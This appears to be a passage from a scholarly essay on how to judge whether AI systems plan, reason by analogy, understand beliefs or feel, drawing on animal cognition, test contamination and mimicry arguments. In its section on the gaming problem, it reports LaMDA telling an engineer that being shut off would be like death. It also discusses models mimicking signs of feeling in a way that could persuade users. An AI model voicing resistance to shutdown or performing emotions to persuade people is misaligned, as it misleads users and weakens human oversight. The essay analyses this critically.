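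The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten discs and 32,767 for fifteen. In a reply called *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Alex Lawsen argued that the longest lists could not fit within the models' output limits. When he asked for a short program that prints the moves, models did well on a tall stack. He also noticed that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the study had no solution. But output limits can't explain every failure, because one of the models failed a solvable river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

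For the tall stacks, whether the first condition holds depends on what Apple's test was supposed to measure. If the function being tested is finding a plan, writing thousands of lines is a separate demand. If it is carrying out a long procedure without a mistake, the writing is a large part of the function, but a puzzle still can't test it when the list of moves exceeds the output limit.

The second condition is harder to meet. The models succeeded again when asked for a program instead of a long list of moves, and the experimenter didn't supply the answer. But the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks, so the program probably appeared many times in the models' training data. They may have reproduced it from memory without being able to plan at all.

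So Lawsen's result is a good reason not to treat the failures on the tallest stacks as evidence against planning, but it isn't good evidence that the models could plan. An assessor could get better evidence by changing one of the puzzle's rules so that the textbook program no longer works, then showing a model a tall, half-finished stack and asking for only the next ten moves. Ten moves would fit within any model's output limit, and the model would have to work them out.

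## Ruling out simpler explanations of a success

A language model that recites a textbook program for the Tower of Hanoi can succeed without being able to plan. The standard warning about such successes is the case of Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s who answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. Many people who watched him believed he could calculate. As Voudouris and colleagues recount, his owner was unknowingly giving him subtle cues to the right answer.

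In a 1907 book, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst described two changes to the procedure that showed Hans was relying on cues from his questioners. In some trials the questioner didn't know the answer, and in others Hans couldn't see the questioner. Hans was usually right in ordinary trials but seldom in either of these. Pfungst then found that questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and that they relaxed and raised their heads a little when the taps reached the right number. Hans stopped when they did this.

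Both changes removed the cue without changing the difficulty of the arithmetic, so a horse that could add would still have succeeded. Hans had noticed movements that his human audience missed, which is a real ability but not the one people credited him with.

### Morgan's Canon

The psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan had proposed a rule for such cases in 1894. According to Morgan's Canon, nobody should explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if one lower on the psychological scale could explain it. The rule gives the right result for Hans, provided that reading tiny head movements counts as lower than adding.

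But people rarely apply Morgan's canon to one another. When a child answers a sum correctly, few adults wonder whether the teacher nodded to signal the answer. The philosopher Elliott Sober objected that the canon guards against overestimating animals' cognitive abilities but not against underestimating them. Millière and Rathkopf quote his alternative: "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism".

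Cameron Buckner made a related complaint in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013). He coined the word "anthropofabulation" for defining mental terms by the human case while exaggerating what people can do. For example, a critic might dismiss a crow's success because the crow relied on a familiar cue, although people often solve the same problem that way. Hume's dictum is the philosopher David Hume's advice that when people and animals share a mental operation, we should explain it the same way in both.

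An assessor can keep what is useful in the canon without the bias by naming a simpler explanation and testing it, whatever the system is. For example, if she suspects that the experimenter is giving cues, she uses an experimenter who doesn't know the answers, whether the subjects are schoolchildren or horses.

### Changing the items

Suppose a pupil gets every subtraction on a practice sheet right. She may have memorised the sheet, so her teacher gives her new problems. Getting these right rules out memorisation only if she hasn't seen them before. That condition is hard to check for a language model trained on much of the internet.

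The pupil may also have a shortcut that works on new problems. Some children take the smaller digit from the larger in every column. This gives the right answer to any problem that doesn't involve borrowing, such as 58 − 23, even if the pupil has never seen it before. The teacher needs a problem on which the shortcut and real subtraction give different answers, such as 52 − 28, where subtraction gives 24 and the shortcut gives 36.

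Another control is to change features that shouldn't matter. Voudouris and colleagues describe image-recognition programs that name objects very accurately, but whose accuracy collapses when someone alters the pictures in ways people can't see. The programs had relied mostly on textures and other surface patterns.

A fall in scores on altered items isn't always evidence of a shortcut, though, because the alteration may have added an auxiliary demand.

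### The letter-string dispute

Researchers who study analogy disagree about this. In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees that abcd changes to abce and must say how ijkl should change. Most people answer ijkm. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave several kinds of analogy problems to people and to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-3 matched or beat people in most settings, and Webb and colleagues concluded that it had acquired a general ability to solve analogies without direct training.

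GPT-3 had presumably seen the alphabet in order many times, so it may only have been continuing familiar sequences. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, tested this by scrambling the alphabet and using steps of two letters instead of one. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters to new places, or replaced letters with symbols. They showed solvers the new alphabet with each problem.

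In one of their alphabets, b and u have swapped places, so b comes after t. If the problem is to replace the last letter of qrst with the next one, a solver who uses the new alphabet answers qrsb, and one who uses the familiar alphabet answers qrsu. As with 52 − 28, the two strategies give different answers.

Lewis and Mitchell also altered digit matrices, which are grids of numbers with one entry missing. Webb and colleagues had always put the gap in the bottom right corner. Lewis and Mitchell moved it, and in a separate variant replaced the digits with symbols.

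| Task | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple letter strings, all alphabets together | 75.4% | 48.8% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| Letter strings with three added complications | 26.0% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |
| Digit matrices, original | 71.5% | | 81.3% | 81.0% |
| Digit matrices, gap moved | 77.1% | | 48.0% | 47.7% |
| Digit matrices, symbols for digits | 70.4% | | 79.0% | 79.2% |

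On simple letter strings, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did much worse with the altered ones. On slightly harder problems, people's accuracy also dropped substantially when symbols replaced letters. If such a drop showed that a solver can't reason by analogy, it would show that people can't do so on the harder problems either.

*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) is a reply to Hodel and West and to an earlier version of Lewis and Mitchell's letter-string results. Webb and colleagues argued that the scrambled problems require a solver to find each letter's position in the new alphabet by counting along a list, which language models do badly. So they tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run its own code. It did about as well as people, while GPT-4 without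 code did significantly worse. Nobody told GPT-4 to use code, and Webb and colleagues say it used code only to find the letters' positions.

Counting seems separate enough from analogy to be an auxiliary demand, since a person can understand that the last letter moves one place along and still lose her place in an unfamiliar alphabet. The code only finds a letter's position, so the solver still has to work out what to do with it.

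However, plain GPT-4 was also told to give only the answer, while the version with code could reason in writing first and typically did, so the written reasoning may have helped more than the code. Lewis and Mitchell had also asked the models to name the letter before or after a given one in each new alphabet, and they generally could. This makes counting a less convincing explanation for problems that need only the next letter.

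This flaw weakens the claim about counting more than the claim about analogy. Neither written reasoning nor code gives a model the answer. Whichever change made the difference, GPT-4 then solved scrambled problems about as well as people, so its earlier failures were poor evidence that it couldn't reason by analogy. However, the researchers used only 60 problems for each step size, and when GPT-4 declined to answer, they reran it until it did. It is hard to read the failures with new alphabets as a sign of trouble with abstraction itself, as the review *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) does, if the same model succeeds once it can write out its steps.

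Counting doesn't obviously explain the digit matrices, where GPT-4's accuracy fell by over 30 percentage points when the gap was moved. GPT-4 could find the gap, and gave its correct position in all nine cases tested. Perhaps it was only good at continuing a text, and a gap in the bottom right corner is where the text would continue. Or perhaps a gap in the middle requires working backwards, which is hard to do in an immediate answer. Lewis and Mitchell deliberately tested only immediate answers, so repeating the test with written reasoning would help decide between these explanations.

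A shortcut seems more likely in Webb and colleagues' third test, where a solver picks which of two stories has the same causal structure as a given story. In their own data, GPT-4 was right in 16 of 18 cases when the correct story came first, but in only 11 of 18 when it came second. Changing the order doesn't obviously make the task harder. Lewis and Mitchell ran the test again with both orders and found that order strongly affected GPT-4's answers but not people's.

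### Models from 2025 and 2026

The models in this dispute are now several generations old, and published results for newer frontier models on scrambled alphabets are hard to find. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested small open models on letter strings in the normal alphabet. After two worked examples, the models had largely mastered problems in which the last letter moves forward in the alphabet, but they did worse when the first letter moves back. On the latter problems, a Gemma model got an unchanged letter right every time but the changed letter only 23.6% of the time, a pattern that mostly copying the string would produce.

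For larger models, the best evidence comes from ConceptARC, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether three reasoning models could state the rule as well as produce the grid. When the puzzles were given as text, OpenAI's o3 got up to 77.1% of the grids right, compared with 73.0% for people. But the best models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's rules.

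In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the shapes by size, then by the number for their colour, and removed the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave a wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, where the answer is the colour in the middle, Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the second-smallest of the least frequent numbers. That happened to produce the right grid, so a score based on grids alone would count it as a success.

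The comparison with people isn't entirely even, because people saw coloured pictures and so couldn't have been misled by the order of the colour numbers. A stated rule may also differ from what the model did, although the grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues examined. They also found that the score understated the models' ability when the models received pictures. Without tools, o3 got at most 6.7% of these grids right, yet a substantial share of the models' rules captured the intended idea.

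A more direct way to catch a rule that worked by luck is to test it repeatedly. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and tested open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on them. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right on average, but every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

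A model with an independent 63.5% chance of solving each grid would get all ten right in only about 1% of puzzles. If the true figure is anywhere near 24%, successes cluster in particular puzzles, as they would if the model had found a general rule for some puzzles and not others. Under the strict measure, one wrong cell in one grid also makes the whole puzzle a failure, so some failures may be slips by a model that had found the rule.

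Newer models may still have trouble with analogies between very different subjects. *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) reports that people reliably solve its puzzles of this kind, while a range of language models do clearly worse.

### Block's stored-table machine

Each of these controls tests a particular rival explanation. The philosopher Ned Block described a rival that no conversation could expose, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that takes a typed conversation test of limited length, say an hour. It works like this:

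1. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite.
2. Programmers go through all of them and keep those in which the second speaker's replies are sensible.
3. When the judge types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that line and types the next line from it.
4. When the judge answers, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and continues in the same way.

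The machine would talk as sensibly as a person for the whole hour, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. It never works anything out, and all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

One objection is that nobody could build the machine. A keyboard with 30 symbols can produce about 10¹⁴⁸ different strings of a hundred characters, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of those strings are nonsense, but the number of sensible ones also grows quickly with length. Block replied that the machine only has to be conceivable, because his argument is about what intelligence is.

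If Block is right, the definition of a capacity such as reasoning has to include how the system is organised, but it still need not mention the system's material or origin. A lookup table on paper or in living neurons would be no more intelligent than one in silicon. It also wouldn't matter whether evolution had produced the table or lightning had assembled it by accident, as in the Swampman story.

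The example conflicts with part of Rouleau and Levin's proposal, that observers should infer cognition from measurable responses. This is still sound advice about evidence, because responses can be very good evidence without being infallible. But if it means that cognition is nothing more than having the right responses, Block's machine is a counterexample. One way to repair the rule is to let "responses" include what happens when someone measures or alters a system's internal parts.

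Block's argument is weaker for simple functions. A robot snail that uses a lookup table to convert the number of recent taps into the size of its next withdrawal is hardly different from the counting robot, because past taps change the size of the withdrawal in both.

### Whether behaviour can be enough

The size of Block's table doesn't refute his point about definitions, but it helps an assessor rule out memorisation. A table of all sums of two numbers below 100 needs only 10,000 entries, so a system that gets such sums right may well have memorised them. For pairs of twenty-digit numbers, the table would need about 10⁴⁰ entries, and a trillion memorised entries would cover only about one in 10²⁸ of them. A system that correctly adds fifty pairs that the assessor picks at random therefore can't be relying on such a table.

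Following Morgan's Canon would also be a mistake here. Looking up an answer is surely a lower faculty than calculating it, but for large sums it is by far the less likely explanation.

Random testing can still miss the fault in a method that almost always works. Suppose a program adds correctly unless a carry has to pass through ten columns in a row, as it does in 99,999,999,999 + 1. A carry passes through a column only if the two digits there add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. About one in a billion random twenty-digit sums would have ten such columns in a row. An assessor would probably never find the fault without thinking to test long carries directly.

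Behaviour can therefore be enough evidence of a narrow function in practice, if the possible items far outnumber what the system could store and the assessor knows where the likely shortcuts fail. It is less decisive for broad abilities such as planning, because nobody has a complete list of shortcuts to test.

### LAPITHS and Centaur

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, are more sceptical about behaviour as evidence of how a system works. They criticise the claims made for Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its makers proposed it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that very different mechanisms can produce the same choices. They use the term "ascription fallacy" for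 concluding from matching results that a machine works as people do.

They focus on a game in which a player first chooses one of two rockets. Each rocket flies to a particular planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. The player then chooses one of two aliens on that planet, who may give the player treasure. Each alien's chance of giving treasure changes slowly. If a rocket goes to its less likely planet and the player finds treasure there, a player who understands the game will switch rockets, because the other rocket is more likely to return to that planet, whereas a player who simply repeats choices that led to treasure will stay with the same rocket.

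LAPITHS has a scoring part and an experimental part. For the score, Da Pelo and colleagues listed four features that theories of human learning ascribe to players:

- They adjust their estimates after each reward.
- They use the flight probabilities to compare rockets.
- They keep information in mind between the first choice and the reward.
- They can hold only three or four items at once.

Centaur got credit only for keeping information in mind, so it scored 0.17 out of 1 for structure. It scored 0.96 for matching human behaviour, but structure made up half of the total, and its overall score for "cognitive plausibility" was 0.42.

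The experiment tested how well five general language models without Centaur's special training could predict people's choices when given a file about the game. Each model's score is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the option the person chose, so lower is better. Giving each of two options a probability of 0.5 scores 0.693.

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 |
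| Llama 4 Maverick with the file | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o with the file | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the file | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with the file | 0.58 |
| A standard psychological model of the game | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1, from which Centaur's makers built it | 0.63 |
| Llama 4 Maverick without the current rewards | 0.669 |
| GPT-5.1 without the current rewards | 0.688 |

Da Pelo and colleagues conclude that a good match with human choices isn't unique to Centaur and doesn't justify calling a system cognitive. They warn that the comparison is approximate, because they estimated their models' probabilities by asking the same question 150 times, while Centaur's makers read its probabilities directly.

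The last two rows of the table are a bigger problem for the experiment. The file listed which aliens would hand over treasure in the current round, which the human players could only guess. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed this information, the two models they retested did little better than chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an ordinary language model can match Centaur under the same conditions.

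The other systems are also language models, so using them as examples of "non-cognitive" systems with matching outputs assumes that language models have no cognition, which is part of the dispute. Block's table avoids this problem because almost everyone agrees that looking up a stored reply isn't reasoning.

Centaur loses marks on the structure score because it can remember more than four items, but a larger memory is no reason to deny that a system learns or plans. The score is reasonable for judging whether Centaur explains how people play the game, which is Da Pelo and colleagues' main interest. They compare such systems with aeroplanes, which tell us little about how birds fly, but aeroplanes do fly. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) applies the same scoring method to analogy, where a low score would likewise leave open whether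 a program can solve analogies.

Their general point about behaviour is still sound. Many mechanisms can produce the same choices, so an assessor who wants to know which one produced them sometimes has to look inside the system.

### Looking inside

Millière and Rathkopf's contrast between a memorised table of sums and a general method of addition shows what we can learn by inspecting a system as well as testing its answers. Suppose two programs have answered the same thousand sums correctly. An engineer opens them and finds a list of sums in one and a procedure for adding digits and carrying in the other. She can now predict that the first will fail on any sum that isn't in the list. She can also check her reading by altering the programs. Deleting an entry from the list should change one answer, and disabling the carrying step should make every sum that needs a carry go wrong.

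Neural networks don't come with labelled parts, but researchers have worked out how some small ones compute their answers. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a network to do clock-style addition and found that it had learned to represent numbers as angles. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 is a turn of 270 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150. Together they make 420 degrees, or one full turn plus 60 degrees, so the answer is 2. The method works for every pair of numbers, including pairs the network never saw in training.

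Finding information inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it. A mechanic can judge a car's speed from the noise of the engine, but the noise doesn't turn the wheels. Similarly, Millière and Rathkopf point out that a researcher may be able to decode a feature from a network's activity even if the feature contributes little to what the network does.

This limits what some results about analogy can show. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) suggests testing whether a model's internal states encode the relations in a digit matrix. In a comparable study of grid puzzles, Mondorf and colleagues found that a model's internal states were similar for puzzles that involve the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, even when the rules differed a lot. This is good reason to suspect that the model has general representations of these operations, but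 it is not yet evidence that the model relies on them to find the answer.

In a more extreme example, Da Pelo and colleagues asked language models to produce activity levels for 14 brain regions along with each choice in the rocket game. The best results had an average correlation of 0.93 with scans of human players. But the instructions included a sample set of levels, so the models may largely have repeated it.

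To find out whether a feature matters, researchers have to change it and see what happens to the answer. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* does this for letter strings. It takes two problems with the same starting letters, one in which a letter moves forward and one in which it moves back. It then copies the activity of one small component from the first problem into the second and measures how far the model's answer shifts. A large shift is evidence that the component helps determine which rule the model follows. Even this test can mislead, because the copied activity may switch on a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

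### Mechanistic chauvinism

After looking inside a system, people may be tempted to reject any method that isn't human. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that if a model does as well as people or better, but by a substantially different method, its method can't be general. Nanda's network does clock-style addition by turning numbers into angles. Hardly anyone adds this way, but the method covers every case, so it would be chauvinism to deny that the network can do this kind of addition.

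One could object that the human method is the natural standard, because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and language models learn from human writing. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start from human abilities, but they think of these as a guide to what to look for, not as conditions that every system must meet.

An unfamiliar method can still be bad. Gemini's rule about shape sizes and colour numbers should be marked down because it gave a wrong answer on the next grid, not because it differed from the human rule. GPT-4's use of code to find letters in a scrambled alphabet was also unlike what people do, but it worked.

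Image recognition is a harder case. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that the invisible patterns that mislead image programs are often real regularities that help the programs classify ordinary new photographs. A program that relies on these patterns has a fairly general way of sorting photographs, but it fails when someone tampers with them. Whether it can "recognise objects" depends on whether the definition requires it to cope with tampering, which the assessor should settle before the test.

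Researchers should apply the same standard to living and artificial systems when deciding whether to inspect their inner workings. They credit children and crows with abilities based on behaviour alone, so insisting on inspecting every program would treat programs differently because of their origin. Inspection is needed when behavioural tests haven't ruled out a plausible simpler explanation. In that case, a crow's success is as doubtful as a program's, though the program is usually much easier to inspect.

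## Using what is known of a system's origin as evidence

How seriously an assessor should take a simpler explanation often depends on the system's past. Suppose a pupil gets full marks in an exam, and his teacher then learns that he saw the paper the night before. He may still know the subject, but his marks are now much weaker evidence that he does, because the teacher has another good explanation for his answers. Neither the answers nor the definition of knowing the subject has changed.

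Seeing the paper is therefore relevant as evidence, though it is not part of what is being judged. A system's origin can matter in the same way, even for someone who denies that mental content needs a history. This is a reason to prefer the weaker reading of the equal-standards rule, which lets an assessor use origin as evidence even though it is not part of what cognition is.

### The likelihood ratio

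The likelihood ratio measures how strongly passing a test supports the claim that a system has a function. It is the probability of passing with the function divided by the probability of passing without it. After a pass, the assessor multiplies her starting odds by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Odds of 1 to 4 mean a probability of 0.2.

In an invented example, a child and a language model take the same written test of whether they understand that people can have false beliefs. The assessor starts by giving both the same odds of having this understanding.

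| | Child | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Odds before the test | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 |
| Chance of passing with the ability | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance of passing without it | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Likelihood ratio | 9 | 1.5 |
| Odds after a pass | 9 to 4 | 1.5 to 4 |
| Probability after a pass | 0.69 | 0.27 |

The model is much more likely to pass without having the ability because its training data may include the test items or close copies of them, a problem researchers call contamination.

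Among a thousand such children and a thousand such models, 200 in each group would have the ability, and 180 of those would pass. Of the 800 in each group without the ability, 80 children and 480 models would pass. So 180 of the 260 children who passed would have the ability, but only 180 of the 660 models that passed would have it.

The assessor then gives the model a new test, written after its training ended, with a likelihood ratio of 6. The model passes, which raises its odds from 1.5:4 to 9:4, a probability of 0.69, the same as the child's. The assessor used the same procedure for both, although the first verdicts differed.

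Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the tests are independent, both among systems that have the ability and among those that lack it. Within each group, systems that passed the first test must be no more likely than the others to pass the second. If the second test is just the first with different names, a model that memorized the first answer will probably get the second right too, and multiplying the ratios will make the assessor too confident that the model has the ability.

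An evaluator has to estimate the chance that a model would pass a test without having the ability being tested. One way is to compare the model's scores on published items and on unpublished items of the same difficulty. She should also count each fact about origin only once. If she lowers the model's starting odds of having the ability because it may have seen the test, and then lowers the likelihood ratio for the same reason, she penalises it twice.

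### Theory-of-mind tests

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or know. In the best-known test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. A child has to say where Sally will look for it. Children who don't yet understand false beliefs usually name the box, where the marble is, so few of them pass by accident.

In 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that the language model GPT-3.5 did about as well on such tests as nine-year-olds. In one of his stories, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and Sam reads the label but can't see inside the bag. Kosinski thought that either the model had theory of mind or the tests didn't measure it, in which case psychologists would have to reconsider what they had learned from testing children.

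Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed the stories so that Sam, a character, no longer had a good reason to expect chocolate in the bag. He then measured the probability GPT-3.5 assigned to "chocolate" as the next word after "She believes that the bag is full of".

| Story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| Original | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
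| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

The model did not fail every time. In the transparent-bag story, it rated popcorn more likely, by 58% to 36%, when the sentence was about what Sam loves eating. Ullman says he didn't list every case he tried, so his results don't give a failure rate. GPT-3.5 is also many generations old, so its mistakes are weak evidence about current models.

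Ullman's argument about models that pass has held up better. He thinks researchers can trust these tests with children and still doubt a language model that passes them, because children get far less input and are probably built differently. This avoids Kosinski's choice and fits the likelihood ratio. A test's validity depends on who or what is taking it, so the same story can be strong evidence about a child and weak evidence about a system that has read thousands of similar stories.

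Ullman also argues that one failure can outweigh many successes. Suppose a program correctly answers 100 questions such as 5 × 5 and then fails on 213 × 261. A program that had only memorised the times tables would also get the first hundred right, so those answers have a likelihood ratio of about 1. If a program that can multiply fails the last question 5% of the time and a memoriser fails it 99% of the time, the failure has a ratio of about 1 to 20, making it much stronger evidence than the hundred successes. The same failure by a person working in her head would be weak evidence that she can't multiply, since most people who can multiply would also get it wrong.

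### Later results on these tests

The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks and beat them on tests of irony and other non-literal language. It adds that the test items were probably in GPT-4's training data. In another study, large models passed a harder form of the Sally-Anne test, about what one person thinks another believes, in its original wording, but did not always pass reworded versions.

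Some of the failures on Ullman's stories may have had little to do with beliefs. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) altered the transparent-container story one step at a time to find where models went wrong. Their results suggest models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise its contents. According to *Understanding Large Language Models*, work from 2025 found that spelling out such implications removes many of the errors on Ullman's stories.

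Knowing about clear plastic is separate from attributing beliefs, so it looks like an auxiliary factor. An experimenter can fairly tell a model that people can see into clear bags, but telling it that Sam recognises the popcorn comes close to stating what Sam believes.

Even if the help was fair, it makes the failures less damaging without making success on the original stories more impressive. Ullman's variations are now public too, and he had worried that any systematic set of test items would become training material. A model from 2026 that answers the popcorn bag story correctly may have been trained on his paper. The same test therefore becomes weaker evidence over time, and an assessor needs to know when it came out and when the model's training ended.

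Tests that require action may provide stronger evidence. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) uses a multi-step persuasion task. Memorised stories about hidden objects would probably help less with such a task, so a pass should have a higher ratio if the task is new to the model.

### The gaming problem

The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch raised a similar worry about sentience in a 2023 essay reproduced by York University's news site YFile (2023). They discuss Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who came to believe that the language model LaMDA had feelings. LaMDA had told him that being turned off would be like death. Such a report from a person is evidence of fear, but LaMDA's training data were full of human descriptions of fear, including the kind people find believable.

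A system without feelings can use human data to mimic the behaviour that persuades people it has them, and the behaviour then stops being evidence of feelings. Andrews and Birch call this the gaming problem. It can arise without anyone intending to deceive. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that grimaces when pressed, so that doctors can practise using the right amount of force, but the robot only converts pressure into a facial expression.

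With animals, researchers look for many different signs of pain, such as tending a wound or giving up something valuable to avoid harm. Birch (2024), in *Testing for Sentience in AI*, says this approach assumes a high likelihood ratio, meaning that the signs, taken together, are much more likely with sentience than without it. He thinks this assumption fails for a system that has information about people's criteria, because a single cause, such as the goal of persuading the user, could produce all the signs. The signs are then no longer independent, so each additional one adds little evidence. Animals don't raise this worry because, as Birch puts it in IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, nobody has to wonder whether a mouse knows what people find persuasive.

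Andrews and Birch would take the possibility of pain seriously in a computer that reproduced an animal's brain neuron by neuron and showed the same signs of pain as the animal. They say the change of material would not be an adequate reason to deny the need for precautions. For other systems, they want researchers to examine the kinds of computation that underlie behaviour. They admit that nobody yet knows which computations matter, and hope to find out by studying animals in which sentience may have evolved separately, such as octopuses and crabs.

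### The mimicry argument

Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, give a more general account of why mimicry weakens evidence. Monarch butterflies are toxic, and predators avoid their wing pattern. In the standard account, viceroy butterflies evolved a similar pattern because predators avoid it, so they would have the pattern whether or not they were toxic. Similarly, a toy says "hello" because children understand the word as a greeting, even though the toy has no intention of greeting them.

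Their argument runs:

1. If a system has a feature because it mimics something else, that feature is not normally enough to infer what it would indicate in the original.
2. An important range of AI systems mimic features that indicate consciousness in people.
3. So nobody can infer consciousness in these systems from those features.

Schwitzgebel and Pober claim only that showing a mimic is conscious would take a further argument. A mimic may still have the feature its appearance suggests, as some viceroy butterflies may be toxic to some predators.

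They are much more willing to attribute consciousness to aliens. If a species from another planet had complex goals, communication and cooperation, they would assume by default that it was conscious, because it would be a strange piece of luck if humans were among the few such species that are conscious. They would not assume this of a robot that behaved equally well but was a mimic. They therefore reject what they call the parity principle, which holds that aliens and robots that perform equally well deserve the same verdict.

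This argument conflicts only with the stronger reading of the equal-standards rule, which forbids using origin as evidence. Schwitzgebel and Pober find it highly plausible that if an alien and a robot matched in everything that matters for consciousness, either both would be conscious or neither would. They think a system's history affects what people are justified in believing about its consciousness, even if it doesn't determine whether the system is conscious. They would also apply the argument to a living mimic from space.

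*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) objects to unequal verdicts of this kind. It argues that if an AI interacts exactly as a person does, treating it differently must depend on something outside the interaction, and that this must be a metaphysical commitment. The first claim is right, but the second doesn't follow. A teacher who discounts a pupil's score after discovering that the pupil saw the exam paper in advance also relies on something outside the exam, but not on a metaphysical commitment.

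### What carries over to cognition

Both arguments are about consciousness, and they apply only partly to learning, memory or planning.

The first premise of the mimicry argument requires a gap between a sign and what it indicates. Behaviour alone never closes that gap for consciousness, but for a cognitive function the gap narrows as the tests become more varied. A toy snail built merely to look as if it habituates does habituate if it passes every test and control for habituation. Similarly, Meertens and colleagues define awareness in artificial systems as the ability to process, store and use information in pursuit of a goal, as distinct from experience. A system that had copied this ability from people would still have it.

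But a test covers only a sample of behaviour, and a mimic may match the sample and nothing else. In Schwitzgebel and Pober's example, when a person writes that Sacramento is the capital of California, this usually shows that she knows it. A language model may write the same sentence only because people do. An assessor can test further, for instance by asking the model to plan a trip that visits three state capitals. So the first premise applies to a single answer or a short published test, but weakens with every new kind of problem the system solves.

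Whether the second premise carries over depends on the system. Slime moulds and the counting robot don't mimic anyone. Language models first learn by matching human text, and Schwitzgebel and Pober think this still explains most of what the models do. They acknowledge that later training can reward correct answers or successful actions, and would drop the argument for systems that learned mainly by interacting directly with the world. This exception matters more for cognition than for consciousness. For example, when GPT-6 Astra had to discover the rules of unfamiliar games, sounding like a person would not have helped it win.

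Schwitzgebel and Pober also say that the obvious way for a system to act reliably as if it had a long-term memory is to have one. An assessor can often argue this way about memory or planning, since it is fairly clear what the behaviour requires, but it is much less clear which behaviour, if any, requires feeling.

The gaming problem applies almost completely to published written tests, because people's criteria for theory of mind are in the training data, just as their criteria for feelings are. But the conclusion that behaviour loses all its value as evidence does not extend to cognition. There is too much writing about fear to remove it all from the data, but an assessor can test arithmetic with a randomly chosen twenty-digit sum whose answer nobody has written down.

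### Dung's case for using animal tests on machines

The philosopher Leonard Dung argued in 2023 that the best tests of animal consciousness are also valid tests of machine consciousness. He agrees that engineers could build a simple machine that passes many of these tests without being conscious. But he compares this with science, where a theory usually gets less credit for fitting the data its author used to build it than for predicting something new. Likewise, he argues, passing a test counts as evidence of consciousness if nobody built or trained the machine to pass it.

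One of Dung's examples is an experiment with people and rhesus monkeys. A cue appeared on one side of a screen, and then a target appeared on the other. Compared with uninformative cues, a cue lasting 250 milliseconds helped both people and monkeys find the target faster, but a cue lasting only 17 or 33 milliseconds, too short for people to see consciously, slowed both down. Dung thinks the same pattern in a machine would be good grounds for believing the machine is conscious, as long as it switched from one effect to the other at a similar signal strength in several different tasks and nobody had designed it to do so.

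His condition makes sense in terms of the likelihood ratio, because building a machine for a test raises the chance that it will pass without having the feature. He also applies the condition sensibly, by asking how a particular machine relates to a particular test. Knowing the designers' intentions isn't enough to answer that, because a machine may become tailored to a test by training on a closely related task, which could easily happen with language models and written tests.

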